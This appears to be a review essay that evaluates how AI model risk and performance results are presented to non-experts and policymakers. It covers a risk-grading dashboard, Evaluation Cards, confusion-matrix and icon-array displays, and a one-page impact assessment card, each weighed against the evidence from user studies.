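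Readers see a grid with one row for each danger, one column for each company or model, and a score and a grade from F- to A+ in every cell. The scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a safer model. Several steps lie between a test question and a grade:

1. The researchers took 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public tests and assigned each test to one of the four dangers.
2. They gave each model the original question. The result doesn't count towards the grade, because the model may have seen the question in training.
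3. They changed the wording, the tone or the framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer.
4. Another AI model placed the request in an invented work situation, with instructions, documents and a conversation.
5. Fixed rules or two AI models graded the answers, and the software combined the results into scores and grades.

Emmerson and colleagues had people check two of these steps. On 95 answers, the AI graders agreed with human raters about as well as the human raters agreed with each other. A person also compared 96 altered requests with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation requests did. If that small sample is typical, a third of the altered requests behind the manipulation grades did not test the intended harm.

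The dashboard's main setting switches between average and worst-case scores. Suppose a refusal scores 100 and full compliance scores 0, and a model gets one harmful request in four altered forms and one work situation. It fully complies with one altered form and refuses the rest. It averages 75 on the altered forms and scores 100 on the work situation, and the mean of those two is 87.5. Its worst-case score for the request is 0. The worst-case setting averages these lowest scores over all requests.

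The worst-case view can separate models that look equally safe on average. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72, but in the worst-case view Llama falls to 36 and Gemma to 50. All 18 models score between 14 and 37 points below their averages in this view. The lowest of several scores can't be above their average, so the size of the drop is more informative than the fact that there is one.

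Readers can also decide how much a model's capability should count against it, on the reasoning that a more capable model could do more damage. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's capability on a separate index and *w* is the weight that the reader sets between 0 and 1, then

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

With *w* at 0, only the model's behaviour counts, and with *w* at 1, only its capability. In between, the order of two models can change, as in this invented example:

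| | Safety score | Capability | Result at *w* = 0 | Result at *w* = 0.5 | Result at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 80 | 63 | 50 |
| Model B | 60 | 20 | 60 | 69 | 80 |

Model A behaves better than Model B but is also more capable, so it ranks below Model B when behavior and capability are weighted equally. A legislator who overlooked the weighting could conclude that Model A was more likely to comply with requests for help with an attack.

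Readers can see much of what the grades conceal by opening a row, which lists the separate tests with a sentence about each and a link to its source. In the version pictured in the paper, Google's B- for weapons of mass destruction includes an A+ for refusing direct requests to cause harm and a D- on requests for more specific, usable help. The row for loss of control depends on a single test, in which models choose between answers about whether they want power, resources or survival. The row for manipulation has 11 tests, but the grades in the two rows look alike. Readers still can't see any danger for which the researchers included no test.

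Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard freely, then rate their agreement with 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. They recruited whoever was easy to reach, so the group may not resemble the public or policymakers.

| Statement, in short | Participants who chose 4 or 5, of 21 |
|---|---|
| I know whether a higher score is better | 20 |
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
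| I can tell whether I am looking at the average or the worst case | 17 |
| The dashboard encourages me to see how other settings change the ranking | 15 |
| I can easily find the source, method and limitations behind a score | 15 |
| I can tell a missing measurement from a poor result | 12 |
| It is clear that one overall score doesn't prove an organisation safe | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

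These answers show how well people thought they understood the dashboard. Nobody tested whether they were right, so someone who believed that an A meant "complies with EU law" could have fully agreed that they understood the score. Emmerson and colleagues express the same reservation. Even so, participants were least confident about the limits of the scores, which matter most to a legislator deciding what else to ask for.

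### Guidance on interpreting scores

Evaluation Cards address this weakness by attaching information about the quality of the evidence to individual scores. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, combine public records of test results with descriptions of the tests and the models. Their site has one view for researchers and another for policy readers, and covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. It shows four kinds of information:

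- whether the report includes the settings that someone would need to repeat the test
- how complete the documentation is
- whether the developer or an outside party reported the result, and known risks in using the test
- whether results from different sources are comparable

Readers can also trace a score to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5 is said to have scored 0.994 on "MATH", a family of mathematics tests. The company Artificial Analysis reported that score for accuracy on the advanced section of one version, MATH-500. Without this detail, a policy reader might compare the score with another model's score on easier or harder questions that go by the same name.

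The software can point out missing information but can't supply it. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and that 98.2% of model-test pairs each had results from only one party. Warnings beside nearly every score won't help a legislator decide which score to believe, though they could help her decide what to require of developers. Comparisons between sources are more informative where they exist. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time.

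Interviews with engineers, evaluators and policy staff helped shape the design, so they show what readers want from it but don't test how readers would use it to make decisions.

### The formats compared

| Format | Intended reader | Detail | What the reader can adjust | Who fills it in | Tested for effect on decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient facts label | Patients | Eight short screens, with extra figures behind a button | Which screens to open | The researchers, for two hypothetical tools | No; 18 patients gave feedback |
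| Mental-health facts label | Patients and clinicians | Eight sections on two levels | Which level to read | The developer | No |
| SMART model card | Hospitals and others assessing a clinical model | Seven sections, partly technical | Nothing in the published card | The developer, with approval by a reviewer | No; tests covered the record-keeping |
| SAS overview | Executives | A pass or fail for each measure, with more in other sections | Which sections to open; the team sets the thresholds | Mostly software; staff write the intended use and limitations | SAS reports no test |
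| Interactive model card | Analysts without formal training in machine learning | Charts and short text, with technical details on request | Groups, example sentences and data | The developer writes the text; software calculates the results | No; 20 analysts gave interviews |
| Systemic Risk Index | Journalists, policy analysts and the public | Grades and scores, with the tests behind them | Average or worst case, weight of capability, company or model | Outside researchers | No; 21 people rated their own understanding |
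| Evaluation Cards | Researchers and policy readers | Single scores with notes on the evidence | Research or policy view | Mostly software, from public records | No; interviews informed the design |

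## Which ways of showing error rates do lay readers understand?

All of these formats have to show how often a model is wrong. In experiments, lay readers understood error rates much better when plain words replaced the technical terms. Graphics sometimes improved understanding further, but the gains were smaller and less consistent.

### One result, four displays

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 people, 20 of whom have a condition. The model flags 18 of those 20 and 49 people who don't have it. It classifies 949 people correctly, so its accuracy is 94.9%. But only 18 of the 67 people it flags (27%) have the condition.

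The hospital could put the result in a sentence: "Of the 67 people the model flagged, 18 have the condition, and it missed 2 others." Readers can see at once how seriously to take a flag, but they can't work out what share of healthy people get a false alarm, because the sentence leaves out how many healthy people took part.

A **confusion matrix** is a table that counts all four possible outcomes:

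| | Has the condition | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Readers can answer any question about the errors from the table, as long as they know whether to read across or down. A patient who has just been flagged needs to read across to see that 49 of the 67 flagged people (73%) are healthy. A manager planning for unnecessary follow-up appointments needs to read down to see that 49 of the 980 healthy people (5%) get a false alarm. In *Visualization of Confusion Matrix for Non-Expert Users*, Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman call reading in two directions tedious and error-prone.

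In a **flow chart**, arrows give the direction:

```
1,000 people ──┬─> 67 flagged ──────┬─> 18 have the condition
               │                    └─> 49 don't have it
               └─> 933 not flagged ─┬─> 2 have the condition
                                    └─> 931 don't have it
```

This chart starts from the model's output, so it suits readers who want to know what a flag means. A chart that first divides the 1,000 people into 20 with the condition and 980 without it would better show what happens to people with the condition.

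An **icon array** is a grid of small figures in which the coloured ones stand for the people affected. Here are the 67 flagged people, with the 18 who have the condition in black:

```
● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●
● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
```

Readers can see without arithmetic that most flags are wrong, but they can't see the two people the model missed, because the display shows only flagged people. A grid of 100 figures representing everyone would also leave them out. Per 100 people, the model finds 1.8 cases, misses 0.2 and raises 4.9 false alarms, which round to two cases found, nobody missed and five false alarms.

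### Plain words first

In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied how people read confusion matrices, using data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They first showed a standard matrix, with headings such as "true positive" and "false negative", to seven interviewees from non-technical university courses and 102 survey participants.

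| Difficulty | Interviewees, of 7 | Survey participants |
|---|---|---|
| Technical terms | 7 | 98% |
| Which direction to read in | 4 | 54% |
| Several layers of headings | 4 | 45% |
| Comparing the quantities | 1 | 10% |

One interviewee knew that a "positive" result from a doctor could mean something was wrong, but couldn't tell whether "positive" here meant "high risk" or "re-offended". A survey participant thought that whoever had presented the data this way "should be fired".

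Shen and colleagues then designed a remedy for each difficulty. To clarify the terms, they kept the table but changed its headings to phrases such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended". A flow chart showed the direction, a tree diagram separated the layers, and a bar chart made the quantities easier to compare. All three graphics also used the plain phrases, so any advantage over the reworded table would come from the graphic.

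The researchers randomly assigned 483 people, recruited through a website for small paid jobs, to one of the five displays. Each person answered 11 questions about two groups of defendants and earned a bonus for correct answers. Four questions asked for a count, four asked for a comparison or a percentage, and three asked what was likely to happen to a new defendant.

| Display | Correct answers, of 11 | "Easy to understand", from 1 to 7 |
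|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix, technical terms | 6.65 | 2.91 |
| Same matrix, plain words | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Tree diagram, plain words | 8.20 | 5.05 |
| Bar chart, plain words | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Flow chart, plain words | 8.91 | 4.76 |

Plainer wording added about 1.5 correct answers and the flow chart added another 0.73, so about two thirds of the total improvement came from the wording. The flow chart was the only graphic that did significantly better overall than the plainly worded table, but its lead over the bar chart could easily be due to chance. None of the displays made people significantly faster.

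People understood more from the flow chart but didn't find it easier. Shen and colleagues suspect this was because it was unfamiliar. A designer who only asked readers which display was easiest would have had no reason to choose it.

Plain words helped most with finding the right count. On the questions about comparisons and percentages, they raised the average score only from 2.63 to 2.86 out of four, a difference that could be due to chance. These questions covered the two percentages that are easy to confuse in the hospital example: the share of people who did not reoffend who had a high-risk label, and the share of people with that label who did not reoffend. The flow chart raised the average to 3.16. If a decision depends on one of these percentages, printing it with a sentence on what it means is probably safer than expecting readers to calculate it.

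### The same facts as text

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, compared a graphic with text. They also used data on reoffending, but they wanted people to understand trade-offs between models, such as the one between false alarms and missed cases. Another is that making errors more equal between groups can increase their total number. Among the models they built, reducing the gap between Black and white defendants from 158 errors to 21 increased the total from 1,253 to 1,651.

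Two groups of participants could move controls to choose a model and see its results. One group saw the results as a confusion matrix with a dot for every defendant, and the other read the same results in words. A third group saw no screen and went straight to the questions. The analysis covered 286 people.

| Correct answers | No screen | Matrix view | Text view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic concepts, four questions | 63.2% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
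| Trade-offs, two questions | 36.7% | 55.8% | 65.6% |

Both screens clearly improved understanding of the trade-offs. The difference between them was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove they work equally well. Judging from the published margins of error, the true difference on the trade-off questions could be anywhere from about 21 points in favor of the text to about one point in favor of the matrix. The study offers no evidence that the matrix was better than the text.

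People who saw the matrix scored 19 points higher on trade-offs than people who saw nothing, but the text group scored 29 points higher. The gains most likely came from the explanations, figures and controls that both screens included. Without the text group, the experiment would have looked like a success for visualization. A study that compares a new visual card with an old technical report has the same problem, because the card usually has plainer words and a different selection of facts as well as charts. To find out what the charts contribute, researchers need a third group that reads the card's contents as well-written text.

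People were also poor judges of their own understanding. The three groups rated their understanding of the trade-offs similarly, even though the group without a screen got almost two thirds of the questions about trade-offs wrong.

Participants still disagreed after they understood the error rates better. When they chose the model that best matched their values, 21.8% picked the one with the smallest gap between groups and 16.8% the one with the fewest errors overall. After using the screens, 22.3% trusted the algorithm more and 25.1% trusted it less. One person thought accuracy of around 70% was fairly good, while another thought the error rate was large. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) develops a method for working out how people weigh each kind of error from their choices between pairs of models. A committee could use it to make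 its members' differences explicit.

### Icon arrays or bar charts?

Icon arrays are common in leaflets about health risks. *Graphical Perception of Icon Arrays versus Bar Charts for Value Comparisons* (Kandel, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested them against bar charts. A committee comparing how many cases two AI tools miss has much the same task as the study's participants, though the study was not about AI.

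In the first experiment, 341 people saw 60 displays for two seconds each, half of them icon arrays and half bar charts. Every display showed two values between 0 and 100, and people estimated the difference. Some saw two plain charts side by side, some saw two charts with the difference in yellow, and some saw a single chart with the difference in yellow.

| Task | Actual difference | Average error, icon arrays | Average error, bar charts |
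|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two charts | 20 to 80 | 5.46 points | 5.99 points |
| Compare two charts | Under 20 or over 80 | 2.37 | 3.64 |
| Estimate the yellow part | 20 to 80 | 3.45 | 5.43 |
| Estimate the yellow part | Under 20 or over 80 | 1.53 | 3.11 |

Icon arrays did better in every row of the table. When the difference is very small or very large, people can count the few coloured or empty figures. Highlighting the difference also helped, and people did best with two icon arrays side by side with the difference in yellow. People with weaker number and chart-reading skills made larger errors overall, but they too were more accurate with icon arrays, although Kandel and colleagues had expected them to do better with bar charts.

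Some of these advantages are tiny, such as half a point in 100 in the first row. The charts also had no numbers except "100" at the top, and they disappeared after two seconds. Kandel and colleagues are confident that most people could work out the difference from any of the charts given enough time. The results are therefore more relevant to a slide that executives see briefly than to a printed page that includes the numbers.

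In the second experiment, people chose between two drugs after a three-second look at survival with and without each one. Icon arrays and side-by-side charts with a highlighted difference again worked well. But participants with weaker skills tended to wrongly choose drugs shown in plain side-by-side charts, even though those charts had led to less accurate estimates. The two drugs often appeared in different kinds of chart, as two vendors' results might. A committee should have both sets of results redrawn in the same format before comparing them.

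### When a clearer chart lowers trust

Understanding a model better can make people trust it less. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) used charts to show 818 people, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning, how a model decided on loans. The charts explained single decisions by showing how much an applicant's age, sex, education, occupation and working hours had pushed the model towards approval or refusal. They did not show error rates. The main version of the model was heavily biased, approving loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test.

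Each participant looked at seven decisions. To measure comprehension, the researchers asked whether the model would approve the loan, which fact mattered most, and which facts pushed towards "yes" or "no". Participants also said whether they thought the model was fair and how far they trusted it to decide on loans for themselves and others.

Kaufman and colleagues first compared six existing kinds of chart. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, though the correlation was weak (−0.28). The analysis suggested this was because they were more likely to notice the bias. Among people who saw the same amount of bias, comprehension made no clear difference to trust.

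Three controlled experiments then tested cause and effect. In the first, everyone saw line graphs of how the model's output would change if one fact about the applicant changed. One group judged the importance of each fact from the shape of the lines, while the other could also bring up exact values by pointing at the graph. Access to exact values raised comprehension (*d* = 0.68) and perceived bias (*d* = 0.22), and lowered trust (*d* = −0.26).

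Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. With a *d* of 0.68, the groups' averages are about two thirds of a standard deviation apart. Another way to understand it is to pick one person from each group at random and ask how often the one with exact values has the higher score:

| Measure | *d* | Person with exact values scores higher |
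|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.68 | 68% of the time |
| Perceived bias | 0.22 | 56% |
| Trust | −0.26 | 43% |

If exact values had no effect, each percentage would be 50. The percentages are approximate because the calculation assumes the scores follow a bell curve, and they did not. Even so, the improvement in comprehension is substantial, while the two changes in attitude are small. Many people who saw exact values trusted the model more than people who did not see them.

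The small effects are also less certain than they look. Each group had only about 75 people, and differences of 0.22 and 0.26 would not normally be statistically significant in groups that small. Yet Kaufman and colleagues report a less than one in 1,000 probability that chance alone would produce such effects. They may have counted each person's answers on the seven loans as separate results, which would overstate the certainty. The comprehension result is large enough to be significant even if they did.

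The other two experiments used a new chart that combined features of the existing ones. In one, the researchers kept the chart but replaced the biased model with a fairer one. In the other, they kept the biased model but made its bias harder to notice, mainly by adding more graphs to the chart.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values added, biased model | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
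| Fairer model, same chart | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Bias harder to notice, same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first two rows, trust changed for good reason. It fell when people could see more of a real defect and rose when the defect was smaller. In the last row, trust rose even though the model was just as biased. Comprehension scores hardly changed, so a comprehension test would not have revealed the problem. Participants could correctly explain each decision without noticing that the model treated women worse. A test of a visual summary should therefore include a model with a serious defect and ask readers whether they noticed it.

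People's own interests mattered more than any of these design changes. Participants trusted the model far more when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that they shouldn't get one (*d* = 1.26). This was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a better chart may do little to lower an executive's trust in a model they expect to benefit from.

### Uncertainty about a single case

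A model can also report a confidence level for one person's result. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. The psychologists tried a model that uses questionnaire answers to suggest treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia.

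For each patient, the software runs the model 100 times, randomly switching off 5% of it each time, and draws the results as a violin plot. This is a rounded shape along a scale from 0 to 100%, thickest at the probabilities that came up most often. Suppose the model gives two patients an average probability of 70% for depression. A report with only the average would show the same number for both, but the violin plot would be short and fat for a patient whose runs range from 66% to 74%, and long and thin for one whose runs range from 40% to 95%.

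The researchers defined "confidence" as the probability and "uncertainty" as the width of the spread. The psychologists often mixed up the two terms but could explain the plots in their own words. One looked for the "big round shape" and where it was on the scale. Another said that if the shapes for different treatments overlapped too much, the team should review the case. As in the study by Shen and colleagues, the technical vocabulary caused more trouble than the idea behind it. But the evidence here is much weaker, because it comes from an interview with five people rather than a test with right and wrong answers.

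A different graphic on the screen caused confusion because it showed the patient's total scores on several questionnaires as bars on one scale, although the questionnaires had different maximums. One psychologist pointed out that a score could look much higher than the depression score just because its questionnaire had a larger range.

A reader can understand a violin plot and still not know the model's error rate, because the plot shows how much the model's answers vary for one patient. A model can give nearly the same wrong answer 100 times. To know whether to trust an answer of 90%, the clinic would have to check how often the model had been right in earlier cases where it gave 90%. The psychologists saw no such figures. They saw that the model often agreed with them, but its developers had trained it on treatment choices by the clinic's own psychologists, so some agreement was to be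 expected.

The psychologists were willing to let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but some objected to letting it reject anyone or make a diagnosis. They also wanted proof that it worked before relying on it.

### Which findings are about comprehension only

Shen and colleagues measured comprehension, along with speed and how easy people found each display. The first experiment by Kandel and colleagues measured only how accurately people read a chart. Neither study can show that a better display changes trust or decisions. The others went further, though not as far as oversight:

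| Study | Test with right and wrong answers | Attitudes | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Ease of understanding | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes | Trust, own understanding | A preferred model, with no right answer |
| Kandel and colleagues | Yes | None | An imaginary choice between two drugs |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Yes | Perceived bias, trust | None |
| Kelly and colleagues | No | Trust, in interviews | What they said they would let the model do |

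No participant in these studies could restrict or withdraw a model in use. The studies also did not measure whether displaying a model's performance changed how often people followed its wrong advice, which requires a different kind of experiment.

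## Do people argue a decision better from a one-page card than from a full report?

In practice, a committee member has to recommend something and give her reasons, rather than read values off a chart. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested a task much closer to this by having 235 people write emails for or against two AI systems, using a one-page card for one and an impact assessment report for the other. People finished faster with the card, and their emails scored much higher. But a well-argued email can recommend the wrong thing, and the experiment can't show which feature of the card helped.

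### How the researchers designed the card

The four researchers, all at Nokia Bell Labs, collected 14 ways of presenting risks and benefits from existing labels and documents, including icons, checkboxes, rankings and traffic lights. They then ran three one-hour focus groups of four people each. Five of the 12 participants were AI developers, three were compliance experts, who check that a system meets legal and internal rules, and four were members of the public. The researchers recruited the first participants through an internal company mailing list, and those participants suggested others, so the group probably knew more about technology than most people.

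The participants listed what they would need from a card. They then read a report on an imaginary system that looks for crime hotspots in CCTV footage, and each sketched a card for it. The researchers derived eight requirements from these sessions, five about content and three about design. The table shows how the researchers met these requirements on the card for a supermarket checkout that identifies customers by face, iris or fingerprint.

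| Requirement | On the checkout card |
|---|---|
| Data | Facial, iris and fingerprint images under "essential", purchase records under "non-essential"; boxes for personal data and possible later uses |
| Models | Name, version and accuracy of the model that handles each kind of data |
| Benefits | Five benefits, such as shorter checkout times, with a grid of who enjoys them |
| Risks and mitigations | Five risks, each beside a measure against it, with a grid of who faces them |
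| Reporting and governance | Helpline, website and address for reporting risks; registered office; certificates |
| Accessible language | Short phrases, a brief description of the system and a coloured risk bar |
| Accessible medium | Strong contrast and a code that readers can scan to open the full report |
| Cultural inclusivity | No icons for types of data; colours based on international research on warnings |

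The risk bar shows the system's class under the European Union's AI Act: minimal, limited, high or unacceptable risk. The checkout is "high" because it uses biometric identification, and the card states this reason under the bar. Some focus group participants had wanted to see at a glance how safe a product was, and one wanted a star rating. But the legal class depends on what the system is for, so two biometric checkouts would both be "high" even if one repeatedly charged the wrong customers.

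Pairing risks with mitigations is more informative. The checkout card in the appendix to *Impact Assessment Card* lists "customer data leak" beside regular security updates, and the risk that customers can't use the technology beside voice-activated and adaptive equipment. A reader can judge each measure against the problem it is meant to solve. Boxes next to each pair show whether the risk affects customers, the store, or institutions and the environment. The researchers call these grids heatmaps, but in the cards they tested, each box was either filled or empty, so readers could see who faced a risk but not how serious it was. After the experiment, the researchers added severity ratings from very low to very high.

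A card's author also decides whether to list an effect as a benefit or a risk. The checkout card lists "reduction in the need for human labor" as a benefit, though a cashier might have called it a risk. Its performance section gives accuracies of 89% to 95% for the three kinds of biometric image, but doesn't separate customers whom the system mistakes for someone else from customers it fails to recognise, a limitation familiar from other formats. The researchers did report precision and recall on a later sample card, for a system that helps allocate housing benefits, and explained both in words.

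### The experiment

Bogucka and colleagues recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public through Prolific, a website for paid studies. All lived in the United States, and the members of the public roughly matched the country's population in age, sex and race. The researchers identified the professionals by the jobs and AI use they had reported to Prolific.

Participants considered two hypothetical systems, the checkout and a number-plate reader in a supermarket car park. The card classed the number-plate reader as limited risk. Each person wrote an email of 50 to 250 words about each system, using the card for one and the report for the other, and the researchers varied the order. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, recommending or advising against the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation running the system,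 either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system.

Two of the researchers, neither of them the first author, rated every email from 1 to 5 without knowing whether its writer had used the card or the report. They looked at how well the email explained the system's use, whether it made a clear recommendation, which risks it covered, which mitigations it covered, and how clearly it was written.

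| Score | What the email needed, in short |
|---|---|
| 1 | No recommendation, risks or mitigations |
| 2 | A weak or unclear recommendation, with at least one risk and one mitigation, loosely connected to the system |
| 3 | A clear recommendation, at least two relevant risks and at least two mitigations for specific risks |
| 4 | A decisive recommendation, more than two risks and more than two practical mitigations |
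| 5 | Also concrete scenarios, a justified order of priority among the risks, and subtle or new risks |

In one email that scored 1, the writer politely welcomed the new system as a way to become familiar with AI. In the sample email that scored 5, the writer advised against the checkout, arguing that security updates were not enough to protect biometric data from targeted theft and that the committee should judge the system by what happens when it fails.

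In the results below, the figure for the report comes before the arrow and the figure for the card after it.

| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality, 1 to 5 | 2.17 → 3.53 | 2.31 → 3.59 | 1.91 → 2.92 |
| Arguments per email | 2.61 → 3.53 | 2.95 → 3.26 | 1.57 → 2.34 |
| Time to read and write | 7 min 40 s → 6 min 5 s | 9 min 55 s → 7 min 24 s | 6 min 34 s → 5 min 26 s |
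| Usability, 0 to 100 | 59 → 67 | 58 → 69 | 49 → 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

Overall, emails scored an average of 3.33 with the card and 2.12 with the report. This is a large effect, more than a standard deviation for both groups of professionals and slightly less for the public. Members of the public who used the card scored higher than compliance experts who used the report, although their task put them at a disadvantage, since somebody thanking a supermarket for its new checkout has little reason to list risks and mitigations.

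Both groups wrote much better emails with the card, but 42% of the professionals preferred the report. One developer preferred it because it had more information to use in the email. With only 65 people in each group, the 58% majority for the card could easily be chance. A hospital that asked its staff which document they wanted might therefore keep the one they use less well.

The "full report" in this comparison was fairly short. Each report fits on a single page of the researchers' appendix, and participants took less than ten minutes on average to read one and write the email. Bogucka and colleagues' report covered the same topics as the card in more words, so participants lost little by reading only the card. For a legislator with a 212-page system card, a one-page card might save much more time than the one to two and a half minutes it saved here, but its author would have to leave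 out far more.

### A good email and a good decision

The scoring closely fits the card's layout. An email needed several risks with matching mitigations, and the card lists them in pairs. A participant could earn a respectable score by choosing three rows and adding a recommendation. Helping people find risks quickly would be a real benefit when they must justify a decision, but it would not mean they had thought harder about those risks. A score of 5 required more, and the sample email earned it by disputing the measures listed on the card.

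Compliance experts were rated 1.28 points higher with the card but made only 0.31 more arguments, a difference small enough to be chance. Their higher ratings must owe more to how they argued than to how many arguments they made. Judging how someone argues is harder than counting their arguments, so it matters who gave the ratings.

The two raters gave the same rating in 85% of cases and settled the rest in meetings with the wider team. They had helped create the card, so hiding the format from them was sensible. But they knew the card's phrases, and a participant who repeated them could have revealed the format. Bogucka and colleagues report no check of whether the raters could guess it. Independent raters who had never seen the card would have made the result more convincing, although favouritism alone seems unlikely to have produced such a large difference.

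A more basic limitation is that there was no correct decision about either system. The researchers let participants choose and gave equal credit for arguments on either side. Emails that rejected a system averaged 3.00 and emails that recommended one averaged 3.01. The experiment can therefore show that people defended their choice better with the card, but not whether they made a better choice.

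The scoring may even discourage one kind of oversight, which is asking for more evidence before deciding. Any score of 3 or higher required a clear recommendation or rejection. A compliance expert might reply that she couldn't approve the checkout until she saw how often it confused customers of different ethnic groups. On a real committee this might be the most useful response, but here it could lose marks for indecision.

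Bogucka and colleagues also don't report whether the format changed the share of people who rejected a system. This omission matters more than the choice of raters. If half of the people with the report rejected the biometric checkout but only 35% of those with the card did, the supermarket would face less opposition with the card, even if the card led to much better emails. The opposite could also be true. The researchers could settle this with their existing data, because they sorted the emails into recommendations, rejections and unclear cases.

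At least about one in seven emails must have been unclear, because the published averages were about 3.0 for emails with a clear position and about 2.7 for all emails, and no email could score below 1. If most of the unclear emails came from people with the report, then part of the card's advantage was that it got more people to take a position. That could help an executive who has put off a decision for months, but it would be less welcome if people took a position because the card made a difficult case look simple.

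People's decisions may be connected to the format they preferred. According to the appendix, people who rejected a system had about 40% lower odds of preferring the card than people who recommended one, and people whose email was unclear had about 60% lower odds. Perhaps people with doubts wanted more detail to support those doubts, or people who like detail find more to object to. Neither explanation implies the card made anyone more favourable to a system.

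### When a card seems too simple

Some participants thought the card was too simple for a complex decision. One developer found it "a little simple" and suspected something was missing from the big picture. Two compliance experts wanted fuller explanations and more guidance on the complicated parts of the system. A member of the public said the filled-in boxes were not useful without an explanation of what they meant.

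People had the opposite complaints about the report. They found it wordy, cluttered and full of jargon, and one said they felt they needed higher education to understand parts of it. A developer objected that it "didn't advise in any direction". Readers are supposed to make up their own minds, but this comment suggests that some hope a summary will advise them. Bogucka and colleagues don't think cards can replace detailed reports, especially where an organisation has to prove that it complies with the law.

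Earlier research also found signs of this suspicion that something is missing. In *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card*, Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues (2023) gave non-experts shorter and longer versions of a model card. According to Bogucka and colleagues' summary, people rated the longer card less understandable and harder to interpret, but they rated the AI slightly less trustworthy when they read the short one. Both findings come from participants' ratings rather than from tests.

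Readers who see less evidence have good reason to be less trusting, and their caution is useful if it leads them to ask for the full report. But they might just be reacting to a document that looks less thorough, in which case they would distrust a good model and a bad one equally. A company that wants customers to trust its product might respond by adding more text, and if readers are judging by appearance, padding could be enough to win back their trust.

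### Separating brevity from graphics

Bogucka and colleagues' card was shorter than the report, used plainer language, had colours and grids, and put each risk beside its mitigation. Any of these differences could have produced the better emails. It matters which, because any competent editor can shorten and reword a report, while a good graphic takes a designer and may need redrawing whenever the model changes.

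Other research gives reason to doubt that graphics did most of the work. In the study by Yu and colleagues, a text view of error rates did at least as well as a graphic one. Experiments on medical information have had mixed results. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, covers three comparisons of tables with ordinary text:

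| Topic | Correct with text | Correct with table |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook for prostate cancer | 64% | 61% |
| Outlook for breast cancer | 61% | 60% |
| Ear infection, with and without antibiotics | 72% | 85% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The same review found that displays with less information were generally easier to understand. In one of the studies, people understood small figures showing the results of two treatments better than figures showing four. Removing information helps only if the decision doesn't depend on it, so a patient who needed to know about the third treatment would be worse off.

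A summary can also help without shortening anything. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* reviews studies of documents for groups that write clinical guidelines, which, like the hospital committee, have to turn long technical documents into recommendations. Of the five randomised trials that measured what readers knew or understood, three found an improvement with a new format and two found no significant difference.

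In one of the successful trials, Rosenbaum and colleagues compared a research review that included a table of its main findings with one that didn't. When asked about patients' risk without the treatment, 93% of readers with the table answered correctly, compared with 44% of those without it. For the risk with the treatment, the shares were 87% and 11%. The trial was small, but the differences were large, even though adding a table makes a document longer. Readers may mainly need a short place to look for the answer. If so, a good first page for an impact assessment report might achieve much of what a separate card does, while keeping the details in the same document.

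Researchers could separate the effects of length and graphics by comparing four versions of the same assessment: a long text, the long text with graphics, a short text, and the short text with graphics. All four would need the same facts, the same plain wording and the same order, with every risk next to its mitigation. Bogucka and colleagues in effect tested only the first and last of these, and the report averaged 2.1 and the card 3.3. The other averages in this table are invented, and each column is compatible with their results.

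| Version | If brevity helps | If graphics help | If people need both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Long text with graphics | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Short text | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Short text with graphics | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the results resembled the first column, an organisation could publish a page of good prose without hiring a designer. If they resembled the second, it could add illustrations to its existing reports. Only the third would justify the full redesign. A fifth version, a long report in its original technical language, would show how much the plainer wording contributes. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the wording contributed more than the graphics.

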